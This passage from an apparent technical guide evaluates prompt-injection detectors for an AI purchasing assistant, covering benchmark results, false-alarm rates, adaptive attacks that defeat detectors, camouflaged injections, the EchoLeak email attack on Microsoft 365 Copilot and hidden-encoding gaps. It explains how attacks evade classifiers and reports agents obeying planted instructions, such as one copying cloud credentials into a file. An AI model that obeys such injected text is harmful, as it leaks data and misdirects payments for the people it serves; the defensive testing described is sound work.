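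| FPR | TPR | Attacks caught | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94.8% | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| 0.5% | 87.8% | 88 | 500 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 65.3% | 65 | 100 | 40% |
| 0.05% | 47.5% | 48 | 50 | 49% |

Raising the FPR from 0.1% to 1% catches about 29 more attacks and adds 899 false alarms, roughly 30 for each extra attack. Whether that is acceptable depends on what someone has to do after each alarm. If the assistant only asks the employee to confirm a payment, 1% may be fine. If a security analyst has to read every flagged message, the team can choose the FPR based on how many false alarms the analyst has time to read. With 2,000 messages a day and time for two false alarms, the FPR has to be about 0.1%.

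The older detectors did much worse on this benchmark. Meta had reported a TPR of 71% at a 1% FPR for the first version of its Prompt Guard classifier, but Jacob and colleagues measured 12.8%. They counted only its "injection" label, so an attack that it labelled as a jailbreak would count as a miss. A 1% FPR required a threshold of 0.99988, which a setting with two decimal places could not express. AUC would have been a poor guide for choosing between detectors. Prompt Guard had a higher AUC than InjecGuard (0.874 against 0.765), but InjecGuard caught more attacks at a 1% FPR (20.4% against 12.8%).

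Jacob and colleagues set their thresholds on the same data they used for the final results, and they recommend that others use separate data. The purchasing team could set the threshold on one month of employees' messages and measure the FPR on the next. The team needs many messages, because at an FPR of 0.1%, 1,000 harmless messages would produce only one false alarm on average.

PromptShield's detection rates don't transfer directly to typed attacks. Its attacks are all in data that an application passes to a model, and it labels all chat messages as harmless because users are unlikely to attack themselves. That is reasonable for a personal chatbot, but the purchasing assistant also has to protect the firm from its own users. A detector trained on PromptShield's labels might learn to let typed attacks through.

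### Harmless messages with suspicious words

Harmless texts can contain words common in attacks, as when an employee writes, "Ignore the previous invoice, the supplier has sent a new one." Li and Liu call false alarms on such texts over-defence, and built a test set called NotInject to measure them.

The researchers ranked words by frequency in collections of attacks and harmless prompts, and picked out those that ranked much higher among the attacks. GPT-4o-mini and three human reviewers with security experience removed words that had little to do with injection, and the rest became the trigger words. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless sentences around them: 113 with one trigger word, 113 with two and 113 with three. Both the model and human reviewers then checked that the sentences were harmless.

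Li and Liu compared the results with detection on a mixture of direct and indirect attacks:

| Detector | NotInject sentences flagged | Attacks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard (first version) | 99.1% | 97.1% |
| deepset | 94.7% | 91.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 43.4% | 48.6% |
| Lakera Guard | 12.4% | 53.2% |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 13.3% | 79.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 28.3% |
| InjecGuard (now PIGuard) | 12.7% | 77.4% |

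Prompt Guard flagged harmless sentences with trigger words slightly more often than it flagged attacks. Llama Guard 3 has the best result in the first column but missed more than 70% of the attacks. A detector that never raises an alarm would get a perfect score on NotInject, so a NotInject score is informative only alongside the detection rate at the same threshold.

To reduce over-defence, Li and Liu fed every token in the vocabulary to their trained classifier, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token the classifier flagged revealed a bias. They had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless sentences using the flagged tokens, then retrained the classifier from scratch with those sentences added to the training data. False alarms on NotInject fell from 35.7% to 12.7%, and detection rose slightly, from 76.0% to 77.4%. However, GPT-4o-mini also wrote the test sentences, so the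 improvement may be smaller on sentences written by people.

Newer guard models do better on this test. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports results by number of trigger words. Llama Guard 4 flagged none of the sentences with one or two trigger words and 2.7% of those with three. Qwen3Guard's rate rose from 0% with one trigger word to 3.5% with three, and the rate for IBM's Granite guard rose from 1.8% to 10.6%. These are general safety models, so their low flag rates may again come with missed injections.

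A small set of harmless examples can fail to reveal over-defence. One detector in *Beyond Pattern Matching* compares a message with known attacks word by word, allowing for substituted words. Adding it to a set of pattern rules caused no new false alarms on the 56 harmless texts in deepset's dataset, but ten new ones on NotInject.

The purchasing team should build its own version of NotInject from real messages about cancelled orders, overridden prices and ignored reminders. The team should report the FPR on these messages separately from the FPR on ordinary traffic.

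### Results for current guard models

Fomin also tested released detectors, and two of the attack categories consist of prompts that a user could type:

| Detector | Jailbreaks flagged | Password extraction flagged | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 48.5% | 100% | 0.4% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 73.6% | 100% | 4.2% |
| Llama Guard | 28.9% | 15.2% | 3.0% |
| Fomin's probe, threshold 0.9 | 59.5% | 68.7% | 3.7% |

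The two perfect scores are hard to interpret because all the password prompts share one system prompt, which tells the model to protect a secret, and no harmless examples in the collection use it. A detector that reacted only to that system prompt would also score 100%. Fomin could exclude a dataset from the probe's training, but not from the training Meta or ProtectAI had already done. Prompt Guard 2 flagged only 37.3% of the indirect injections, so its results on typed attacks are weak evidence of how it performs on other channels.

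*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) compares fifteen guard models and was written by the makers of one of them. It reports that Llama Guard 3 detected 71% of a set of English prompt injections, while the newer and larger Llama Guard 4 detected 66%. The set contains no harmless texts, so it cannot be used to measure FPR. Llama Guard 3 caught 28% of the attacks in Li and Liu's mixture, which shows how much a detection rate depends on the choice of attacks.

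The highest recent scores come from *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), a test of models that classify a prompt in a single pass. The test used 125 attacks and 125 harmless prompts, 50 of which contained security terms. Three of the models had an AUC between 0.996 and 0.998, and no model with at least 4 billion parameters flagged a harmless prompt.

With only 125 harmless prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the false positive rate still reaches 2.9%. At that rate, if one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, about 97% of alarms would be false even if the detector caught every attack. Lowering the upper limit to 0.1% would require about 3,700 harmless prompts without a false alarm.

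### Attackers who adapt to the detector

All of these rates come from fixed attacks, which were written without trying to beat the detector under test. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the text after seeing how the defence responds. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences this way in *The Attacker Moves Second*, using automated search, reinforcement learning and a contest with more than 500 people. The ASR was above 90% for most of the twelve, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

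Four of the defences were detectors placed around a model. The automated search reached an attack success rate above 90% against ProtectAI's detector, Prompt Guard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% against PIGuard. Many of the successful attacks read like ordinary office instructions, and a threshold low enough to catch them would have flagged many harmless texts too.

The injections were in data that the agent read, and an attack counted only if it also changed what the agent did, so these figures are not miss rates for direct input. The search program received the detector's score after each attempt, which a product would normally hide. Hiding it helps less when the detector is free to download, because attackers can run their own copy.

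Most later studies also find fixed tests too optimistic, though the size of the effect varies. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the average ASR against a set of defences on Qwen3-4B rose from 21.7% with the best fixed attack to 41.8% with the best adaptive one. The fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 that the researchers had selected as vulnerable, so the selection may explain part of the rise. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) covers nine set-ups and more than 20,000 adaptive attacks designed to extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Ordinary code that checked the model's answers before delivery let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks, but code can find a known secret much more easily than it can detect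 a fraudulent payment.

*WARD* (2026) offers the strongest case for detectors. It trained a guard for web agents through repeated rounds of attacks aimed at the guard itself. The guard kept near-perfect detection under guard-targeted attacks that sharply reduced existing guards' detection rates. Nasr and colleagues had pointed out that in image recognition, this kind of training gave real robustness only against the types of attack used in training. An attacker with a different method may still get past the guard.

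Combining detectors has weaker support. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, revising attacks against one detector cut the number it caught from 19 of 20 to none. In another experiment, attacks revised against a second detector got past it every time, but the full set of detectors caught them all. The attacker had not revised those attacks against the full set, however. Nasr and colleagues attacked combinations of guardrails and still got through.

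Apart from sampling error, a detection rate measured on fixed attacks is therefore an upper bound on the rate against an attacker who can adapt, because that attacker can reuse the most effective attack from the test set or find a better one. The rate against careless attackers may be higher than the measured rate.

An attacker gains from repeated tries even without improving the text. If a detector catches 82% of attempts and its misses are independent, at least one of ten attempts gets through 86% of the time (1 − 0.82¹⁰). With user input, the firm knows which account sent each message and can suspend it. Suspending the account at the third alarm would cut the chance to about 45%, and at the first alarm to 18%. But at a 1% FPR, an employee who sends 20 messages a day would set off about one false alarm a week, so suspension at the first alarm would soon lock out most of the purchasing department.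 This calculation covers only attacks that are complete in a single message. Attacks that a user builds up gradually need a separate test.

The team should run both fixed and adaptive attacks on its detector and record how many attempts it gave the attacker. The number of attempts affects results for models as well as detectors. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that the most robust model resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries and 66% at the largest budget.

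## Test detection on tool outputs and retrieved documents

Much of what an agent reads comes from tools and looks nothing like a message a person would type. In the purchasing assistant, the mail tool returns records with a sender, a date and a body, and the payment tool returns a one-line confirmation. A detector that does well on typed messages may miss injections in these outputs or flag outputs that contain none.

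Liu's October 2026 comparison tested fifteen downloadable detectors on text of this kind. It also tested two general-purpose models as judges, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

### Replay the tool calls without a model

A test like this needs outputs that are known to be harmless. AgentDojo lists the tool calls that solve each of its 97 user tasks. Liu ran those calls from a script, without a language model, and saved each output exactly as an agent would have received it. This gave 339 outputs that can't contain an injection, because the runs included no attack.

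Liu then planted an attack at every point in the simulated data where AgentDojo allows one, ran the same calls again, and labeled outputs that differed from the clean run as injected and the rest as harmless. This works only because the script makes the same calls each time. A live model might choose different calls, which would change the outputs for reasons unrelated to the attack.

Liu first tried searching the outputs for the attack text, which seems simpler. The search missed every output with one of the multi-line attacks because AgentDojo writes its outputs in YAML, a format for structured records that breaks long text across lines. It labelled those outputs harmless, so a detector that caught the attack would have appeared to raise a false alarm.

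The main results come from three test sets:

| Test set | What the detector reads | Harmless | Injected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Simulated office, travel, banking and Slack records in YAML, with three of AgentDojo's own attack wordings | 585 | 432 |
| τ-bench | Records from a simulated retailer and airline in JSON, with attacks in product names | 1,533 | 584 |
| BIPIA | Emails, tables and programming answers with inserted commands | 1,200 | 2,435 |

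τ-bench has no built-in attacks. Liu added 62 attack instructions from another benchmark, InjecAgent, to the product names, because on a real marketplace an outside seller could write those.

### Detection rates on the three test sets

For each test set, Liu adjusted every detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of the harmless texts. The table shows the share of injections that six of the detectors and both judges then caught.

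| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.5% | 73.8% | 90.8% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |
| Qwen judge | 14.9% | 57.4% | 54.3% |
| Llama judge | 8.3% | 55.3% | 78.3% |

A team that chose its detector by BIPIA score would have picked PIGuard, which caught almost none of the injections in AgentDojo. This could easily happen, since Mozilla.ai's 2025 comparison of nine guardrails used BIPIA's email and table tasks and, as Liu points out, concluded that PIGuard detects indirect injection effectively.

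Testing on one agent benchmark isn't enough to choose a detector either. Prismor and Sheltron, both released in 2026, ranked in opposite order on AgentDojo and τ-bench. Liu compared the benchmarks' rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of detectors and 0 if they agree on half of the pairs. Tau was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo and 0.28 between AgentDojo and τ-bench, which disagreed on more than a third of the pairs.

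At its default threshold of 0.5, PIGuard caught 73.1% of the AgentDojo attacks but also flagged 20.0% of the harmless outputs. Some harmless outputs scored as high as the attacks, so raising the threshold enough to let them through reduced the share of attacks caught to 2.1%.

The AgentDojo figures depend on very few harmless outputs. An output that an attack doesn't touch is identical in every run, so the 585 harmless outputs are 195 outputs counted three times, once for each attack wording. A 1% FPR allows only five false alarms among the 585, and one harmless output with a high score causes three of them. A few such outputs gave the Llama judge's 55.3% a wide 95% confidence interval, from 27% to 75%. Liu also chose each threshold on the same harmless texts used for the results, which favours the detectors slightly.

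### False alarms on ordinary records

In one of AgentDojo's banking tasks, the user wants to change a password and pay a bill. After the password change, the agent receives a one-line confirmation, which PIGuard scores at 1.00, the highest possible score. A system that drops flagged outputs would fail this task, although nothing malicious had happened.

Liu therefore counted a task as blocked if the detector flagged any of its harmless outputs. The figures below are from runs with no attacks, at the default threshold of 0.5.

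| Detector | AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks blocked | τ-bench outputs flagged | τ-bench tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 66.9% | 80.3% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 11.0% | 20.9% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 46.2% | 67.7% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 4.4% | 6.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
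| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 1.6% |

A team can't predict these rates by testing a detector on ordinary prose. ProtectAI v2 flagged only 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails, so a test on the purchasing inbox would have made it look safe for the payment tool too.

Ranking the detectors by false-alarm rate gave more consistent results across the two agent benchmarks (Kendall's tau of 0.67) than ranking them by detection rate. Liu concludes that false-alarm behaviour on tool outputs is a stable property of a detector. This holds for the ranking but not for the rates, since Prismor flagged seven times as many outputs on τ-bench as on AgentDojo. A team can use published results to rule out the worst detectors, but it still has to measure the false-alarm rate on its own tools.

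Some of these false alarms may be easy to remove. If a tool always returns the same sentence, the software can allow any output that matches it exactly, because an exact match can't contain injected text. This wouldn't help with outputs that vary, such as transaction lists.

### Training data in the same form as the test

PIGuard's training data is public, so Liu could search it for the test material. The training data contains 1,116 complete BIPIA texts, including emails and tables with attacks already inserted. BIPIA divides its attacks into a training half and a test half. Liu found 65 of the 75 text attacks from the training half in PIGuard's data, and none of the text attacks from the test half.

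The main results use only attacks from the test half, which PIGuard was not trained on. Including the other half would have raised its detection rate only slightly, from 95.1% to 97.9%. But both halves came from the same process, and BIPIA inserts them into the same kinds of document. PIGuard's training data also included 31% of BIPIA's harmless emails. Its 95.1% is therefore inflated in the way that Fomin measured by holding out whole datasets.

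PIGuard had trained on 53 of the 62 InjecAgent attacks, but as short prompts rather than inside tool outputs. On τ-bench, it caught 52.1% of the outputs containing an attack it had trained on and 55.8% of those containing one it hadn't. Training on an attack's wording apparently didn't help PIGuard detect it in a product record. With only nine unseen attacks, the comparison can't rule out a small benefit, but it does rule out the idea that a detector only needs a longer list of known attacks.

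The developers of Horizon-Labs published the script that assembles its training data, which includes five public datasets of injections planted in documents and tool responses. Liu found no BIPIA attack, AgentDojo attack wording or InjecAgent instruction in those five datasets, yet Horizon-Labs came first on both agent benchmarks. The search could find only exact copies, so it may have missed paraphrases.

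Liu concludes that a detector works on inputs similar in form to its training inputs. The evidence is good for PIGuard and Horizon-Labs, the only two of the fifteen detectors with enough public data to check. Other results fit the conclusion less well. Sheltron was trained on agent data, according to its documentation, but it caught only 20.1% of the AgentDojo attacks. Prompt Guard 2 caught more than half of the attacks on both agent benchmarks, although its documentation doesn't mention such training. Training on tool outputs is a good reason to shortlist a detector, but the detector still needs to be tested.

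### Record keys, source labels and the user's request

A detector can score the same content differently depending on how the software formats it. A YAML record puts a key, such as "amount" or "recipient", before each value. When Liu removed the keys from the AgentDojo outputs and gave PIGuard only the values, its FPR fell from 20.0% to 6.7% while its detection rate stayed at about 74%.

Source labels can matter even more. Sheltron accepts a tag for a text's source. Tagging tool outputs as tool results instead of "other" cut its false positive rate from 85.6% to 4.4% on τ-bench and from 28.6% to 10.6% on AgentDojo. A team that leaves the tag at a generic value could reject a usable detector.

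These changes did little to improve detection at a low FPR. Removing the keys raised the share of AgentDojo attacks that PIGuard caught at a 1% FPR from 2.1% to 3.0%. Sheltron caught 20.1% of the AgentDojo attacks with the correct tag, down from 30.3% with the generic one.

Telling a detector what the user asked for doesn't always help. The two judges had this information and did reasonably well on the agent benchmarks, though not as well as the best dedicated detectors. But Sheltron did worse when Liu gave it the user's request through an input field that its documentation doesn't explain. Its detection rate on AgentDojo fell from 20.1% to 9.0%, and its default-threshold FPR on τ-bench rose from 4.4% to 69.7%.

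### Attacks that don't ask for an action

The AgentDojo attacks all try to make the agent do something consequential, such as send money or forward a file. BIPIA also includes commands to perform an unrelated task and commands to change the answer to the user's question. PIGuard caught 93% of the unrelated-task commands at a 1% FPR, the first version of Prompt Guard caught 39%, and no other detector or judge caught more than 20%.

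The detectors differed on the remaining groups. Sheltron caught 87% of the commands to change the answer but only 16% of one class of attacks on code. The Qwen judge caught more than 60% of the attacks on code but only 1% of the commands to change the answer. Liu's prompt asked the judge about actions and tasks that the user did not request. A broader question might have caught more attacks, but Liu did not try another wording.

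The team should test attacks that change an agent's answer, even if its main concern is payments. These attacks can do more damage than an injected task that is unrelated and harmless, which may only waste the purchasing assistant's time. For example, injected text on a supplier's website could make the web-research agent leave a fraud conviction out of its report. No tool call would look wrong, and an employee might approve the supplier.

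Liu tested only fixed attacks, so the detection rates are upper bounds against an attacker who adapts. The tools were simulated, and real web pages and long documents are messier than records from a small database. Liu put the τ-bench attacks in product names, and another field might have favoured other detectors. Liu, the sole author, used Anthropic's Claude to write the code, run the experiments and draft the text. The code is public, so other researchers can check the figures.

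### Injections that read like part of the document

The AgentDojo attacks are explicit commands to the model. An attacker can also write a passage that fits the surrounding document, such as a paragraph in an earnings report that uses an analyst's usual vocabulary to argue for selling the shares. Pai (2026), in *Blind Spots in the Guard*, calls this domain camouflage.

Pai prepared 45 tasks, 15 each in finance, law and general questions. Each task had a document of 200 to 400 words and a wrong answer that the attacker wanted. The detector was a language model whose prompt contained three examples of injected text and two of clean text, and it returned a verdict with low, medium or high confidence. All three injected examples were plain commands or claims of authority.

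| Detector model | Plain injections caught | Camouflaged injections caught |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93.8% | 9.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | 55.6% |

The drop appeared in all three subject areas. Pai also found no case where either model caught the camouflaged version of an attack but missed the plain one.

Confidence was high in 118 of Llama's 122 misses and 58 of Gemini's 60, so sending uncertain verdicts to a human reviewer would have caught very few of these attacks. The confidence score had only three levels, though, and Pai didn't test whether a finer one, such as the probability that the judge assigns to "Yes", would separate the two kinds of text better.

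Adding one camouflaged example for each subject to the detector's prompt helped Gemini much more than Llama. Gemini's detection rate rose from 54.8% to 90.4%, and Llama's rose from 11.1% to 19.4%. Pai suggests that only the stronger model could work out the general pattern from three examples.

Pai reports no false-positive rate, which makes Gemini's improvement hard to judge. Real earnings reports also contain recommendations, and the new examples may have taught Gemini to flag any recommendation. The 45 clean documents could have shown whether this happened. A purchasing team would face the same problem with a line saying that a supplier's bank account has changed. Real suppliers do change banks, so the text alone may not show whether the line is fraudulent, and the team may have to phone the supplier.

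Some of the figures disagree, but the differences are too small to affect the main finding. The paper reports 135 camouflaged runs for Llama, but its 122 misses and 14 catches add up to 136. It also gives Llama's detection rate before the added examples as 9.7% in one place and 11.1% in another. Both models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so the size of the drop may not hold for a current model used as a judge.

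Pai also tested Llama Guard 3, which caught 11.1% of the plain injections and none of the camouflaged ones. This is weaker evidence than it seems because Llama Guard 3 screens for harmful content such as violence and hate speech, not for injections. Pai also hadn't saved the original camouflaged texts and used substitutes for this test.

Camouflage hid the injections from the detector, but it didn't always make agents more likely to follow them. A single Llama agent followed 18.9% of the plain injections and 11.8% of the camouflaged ones, while a single Gemini agent followed 55.4% of the plain injections and 65.9% of the camouflaged ones.

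### The debate experiment

Pai tested whether agents resist such attacks better when they debate one another. Three agents each gave an answer, then revised it over three rounds after reading the others' arguments. A majority vote decided the outcome, except on open questions, where a judge model decided. Pai then divided the attack success rate of the debate by that of a single agent, so a ratio above 1 means attacks succeeded more often with debate.

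| Model | Plain injections | Camouflaged injections |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.4 | 9.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.76 | 0.63 |

The 9.9 figure can't be right if the single-agent rate was 11.8%, because the debate's success rate would then be 117%. According to a note in the paper, the Gemini ratios use the single-agent results from the main experiment, so the Llama ratios may use a different baseline that the paper doesn't give.

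Pai attributes the Llama result to conformity, with agents adopting the injected position because they can't recognise it as hostile. But when only one of the three agents received the injected document, none of the other Llama agents adopted the injected position, which contradicts this explanation. In the same setup, 28.2% of the other Gemini agents did adopt it. The experiment gives some reason not to rely on debate as a defence with a weak model, but it doesn't establish how much worse debate makes things or why.

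### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) shows that text written like ordinary correspondence can get past the detector in a commercial product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their emails, files and chats. According to Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, an outsider only had to send an employee an email. If the employee later asked Copilot a question and its search retrieved that email, the instructions inside could make Copilot send confidential data from its context to the attacker, without the employee clicking on anything.

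Microsoft had placed a classifier in front of the model to stop this kind of injection. Ravia, whose team at the security firm Aim Labs discovered the flaw, writes that the email got past the classifier because the instructions appeared to address the employee and never mentioned an AI. Aim Labs was testing from outside Microsoft, so its explanation is based on which emails got through, not on the classifier's scores.

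The article considers emails containing prompt injections hard, though not impossible, to detect. Ravia attributes the difficulty to a shortage of good training data about real injections, which can cover any topic and use any tone or language. The article promotes Aim's own guardrail as a solution but gives no detection rate or false positive rate for it.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study of the incident, lists two safeguards that failed after the classifier: a filter meant to remove outside links from Copilot's answers and a browser rule meant to limit which sites the page could contact. If either had held, the missed email would not have led to data theft without the user clicking anything. Microsoft (2025) separately describes detection as one layer of its defences, alongside marking untrusted text and blocking known ways of sending data out.

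Reddy and Gujral report that Aim Labs built a working demonstration in January 2025 and that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers that May. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* gives the severity score as 9.3 out of 10 and cites Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild. EchoLeak was therefore demonstrated on a real product, but there is no known theft. A single case can't show how often the classifier missed attacks or how many cruder ones it stopped.

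### A guard trained on subtle attacks in tool outputs

The results so far don't show whether a detector could catch these subtler attacks if it were trained on them. *AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) tested this with simulated versions of 24 business services, including Gmail, Salesforce and Jira. Its attacks exploit details that the user didn't specify. For example, a user asks the agent to email a summary to the owner of a customer account, and a note in the customer's record supplies the attacker's address.

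Without a guard, these attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 32% of the 215 scenarios and against Gemini 3 Flash in 81%, with six other models in between. Dingeto and Leeney kept only scenarios in which an attack had at least partly succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5, so the rates would be lower on an unselected set.

They then trained a small DeBERTa classifier, AgentRedGuard, on 660 tool outputs with attacks and 3,070 harmless ones. The training data left out Slack, Linear, Salesforce and the calendar. The table compares AgentRedGuard with four existing guards on attacks from those services, all at a threshold of 0.5.

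| Guard | Attacks caught, of 133 | Harmless outputs flagged, of 110 |
|---|---|---|
| AgentRedGuard | 132 (99.2%) | 0 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 13 (9.8%) | 15 (13.6%) |
| WildGuard | 2 (1.5%) | 0 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 0 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0 | 0 |

The same small version of Prompt Guard 2 caught 60.9% of the AgentDojo attacks in Liu's comparison. Part of the difference may come from the threshold, because Liu set it for a 1% FPR and Dingeto and Leeney did not. The attacks' wording probably matters too, since AgentDojo's are undisguised commands.

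AgentRedGuard caught a smaller share of attacks when they were less like its training data. Claude models wrote all of the training attacks, and the guard caught 85.5% of attacks written by GPT-5.4-mini and 90.0% of those by Gemini 3 Flash. When Dingeto and Leeney left one of the three main attack types out of training, the guard caught between 82% and 89% of that type. It also caught 88.2% of the attacks in which text from one service made the agent act in another. These rates are high, but they suggest that the 99.2% is too optimistic for attacks from an unfamiliar source. Dingeto and Leeney say that the guard relies on surface features that recur in the attacks, which an attacker could learn to avoid.

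The false-positive result needs more caution. The attacks in the test came from services left out of training, but the harmless outputs came from the same pool of services as those in training, so the test doesn't show how often the guard would flag harmless outputs from a new service. Fomin's probe, for example, flagged far more of the Enron emails when it had not trained on any of them. Even for familiar services, no false alarms in 110 outputs is compatible with an FPR of up to 2.7%. At that rate, nearly all alarms would be false when attacks are rare.

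With the guard in place, the success rate of attacks that had previously worked fell from between 86% and 88% to about 11% for three models. These tests replayed the same attack texts, so the attacker could not adapt to the guard. Most of the texts also came from services that the guard had trained on. Both authors work for StackOne, which keeps the official scenarios private to keep them out of training data. Other researchers can still download the guard and test it on their own material.

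Dingeto and Leeney also tried giving their classifier the user's request along with the tool output. At first, it caught every attack with no false alarms. But when they paired harmless outputs with requests from the attack scenarios, it flagged 80% of those outputs. It had learned to recognise which requests came from the attack set. After they corrected the training data, the request had no effect on the classifier's results. Any team testing a detector that takes the user's request as input should run the same check.

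Probes have similarly high detection rates and similar limits. In *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think*, Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2026) read the activations of nine open models while the models processed a tool's output. At a 5% FPR, their probes caught between 86% and 100% of the runs in which the agent went on to obey the attacker. The probes worked less well on activations read later, when the agent was already committing to a tool call. For Qwen3-14B, the detection rate fell from 97% to 53%.

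All of those runs used AgentDojo's banking tasks, with 16 user requests and nine attacker goals. Zhu and colleagues held back a fifth of the runs for testing but don't say whether they kept any request or goal out of training, so the probes may have learned those particular tasks. A 5% FPR would also be high for an agent that reads several tool outputs per task.

### Test on the system's own tool outputs

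Since published rates transfer so poorly, the purchasing team should repeat Liu's procedure on its own tools. It can rerun the tool calls from a few hundred completed invoices, in order, on a frozen copy of the data with real payments switched off. It should save each output after the software has added its keys, labels and line breaks, because a detector will receive the text in that form. If a search tool returns passages from long documents, the team should save those passages.

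Old invoices and emails may contain real injections, unlike AgentDojo's records, which are harmless by construction. Someone should check them, especially the texts that a detector flags. The team should also run the clean calls twice. Any output that changes between the two runs, perhaps because it contains the current time, needs fixing before a comparison with the attack run is meaningful.

The team next plants attacks wherever an outsider could write, such as the body of an email, a line of an invoice or a page on a supplier's website. It can use published attacks with harmless goals, such as a transfer to a test account. The set should include undisguised commands, passages that sound like normal business correspondence, and attempts to change an answer without triggering any action. The team then repeats the same calls and labels each output by comparing it with the clean run.

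In some runs, the team should plant harmless text in the same places, such as a genuine notice that a supplier has moved to a new bank. Otherwise, a detector could score well by flagging any invoice with an extra paragraph. The team can also use these runs to measure the false-positive rate, which is missing from Pai's experiment.

To set the FPR, the team divides the harmless outputs into two groups, keeping all outputs from each supplier together so that near-identical invoices don't end up in both. If the first group has 1,000 outputs, a threshold that flags the ten with the highest scores gives an FPR of 1%. The team then checks that rate on the second group. If the detector flags ten of another 1,000, the true rate is probably between 0.5% and 1.8%. The uncertainty is larger if many of the outputs are copies of the same confirmation. The team should use the same threshold when it counts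 how many planted attacks the detector catches.

Finally, the team counts blocked tasks, because the same FPR can block very different numbers of them. Each invoice produces three tool outputs, so 200 harmless invoices produce 600. At a 1% FPR, the detector flags six outputs. This blocks 3% of the tasks if the six outputs come from different invoices, but only 1% if they come from two. A detector that always flags the payment confirmation would block every task. Because the confirmation arrives after the payment, an agent that never receives it might also pay the invoice again.

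The team should keep separate results for each tool and each kind of attack, and pass the missed attacks to the agent in the test copy to see which ones it follows. The team can easily repeat the test with the saved calls, and should do so whenever a tool supplier changes an output format, since Liu's results with keys and source labels show that formatting alone can multiply false alarms.

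## Test structured fields and hidden encodings

A detector can be accurate on everything it receives and still miss an injection if the agent receives a different version of the text. In the purchasing assistant, the mail tool might send the detector only the body of an email but send the agent both the body and the name of the attached file, so an instruction in the file name would reach the agent unchecked. Even when both receive identical characters, the detector can miss an encoded instruction that the agent is able to decode.

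The two versions can come apart at five steps:

| Step | What happens | How the versions can differ |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Software takes the text out of a PDF, web page or program | The detector gets only the visible text, and the model also gets the hidden text |
| Parsing | Software splits a record into fields | The detector gets only some fields, or gets them one at a time |
| Truncation | Software cuts a long text at a limit | The model gets the end of the file, and the detector doesn't |
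| Rendering | A screen displays the text | A person approves what the screen shows, and the model gets the characters behind it |
| Decoding | Something turns an encoded string back into words | The detector scores the string, and the model or one of its tools decodes it |

*Investigating Detection and Obfuscation of Prompt Injection Attacks Against Software Reverse Engineering* (2026) shows how much extraction can matter. It covers agents that analyse executable programs, some of which contain injections. A classifier flagged all 20 malicious programs when it read the strings that one analysis tool had pulled out of them. When another tool reconstructed the code of the same programs, the classifier flagged only 15 of 24 functions, although its training data included output from both tools. (Four programs had two functions each, so some of the unflagged functions may have been harmless.)

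Scanning each parsed field separately can miss an attack spread over several fields, because no single field looks suspicious. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), a study of agents that make payments, rates its own input scanner as only partly able to catch identifiers split this way. Also scanning the whole record can help, but the record's keys may cause more false alarms, as they did for PIGuard.

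Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, found an extreme case of truncation in their own defence, CASCADE. One stage was meant to check a tool server's responses, but in the tests it received the first 100 characters of each input. Without CASCADE's optional language-model review, this stage caused 27 of the system's 51 outright blocks. Of those 27 blocked inputs, 23 were harmless, including a question about resetting a forgotten password. According to the documentation, the stage had flagged nothing. They discovered the mistake only when they went through the log record by record.

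The purchasing team can look for such gaps by saving the exact string that enters the detector and the exact string in the request to the model, then comparing them with a program, since some characters are invisible on a screen. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) also recommends checking that the detector and the production model split text with unusual characters into tokens the same way.

### File names, configuration files and logs

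*INFUSE* covers more kinds of structured text than most benchmarks. Its 40 tasks include fixing bugs, writing documentation and migrating a database, and the agent does them in an isolated container, issuing one shell command at a time. The 56 attacks can be planted in file names, file contents, configuration files, terminal output or archives. The software labels what the agent reads as one of 12 types of surface, such as a configuration file, repository metadata, a log or an error message.

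Some of these surfaces exist before the agent starts, while others appear only when it runs a command. Scanning all the files beforehand won't catch an error message that a program prints later. In one INFUSE run, a fake security notice in a command's output led GPT-4o-mini to copy cloud credentials into a project file.

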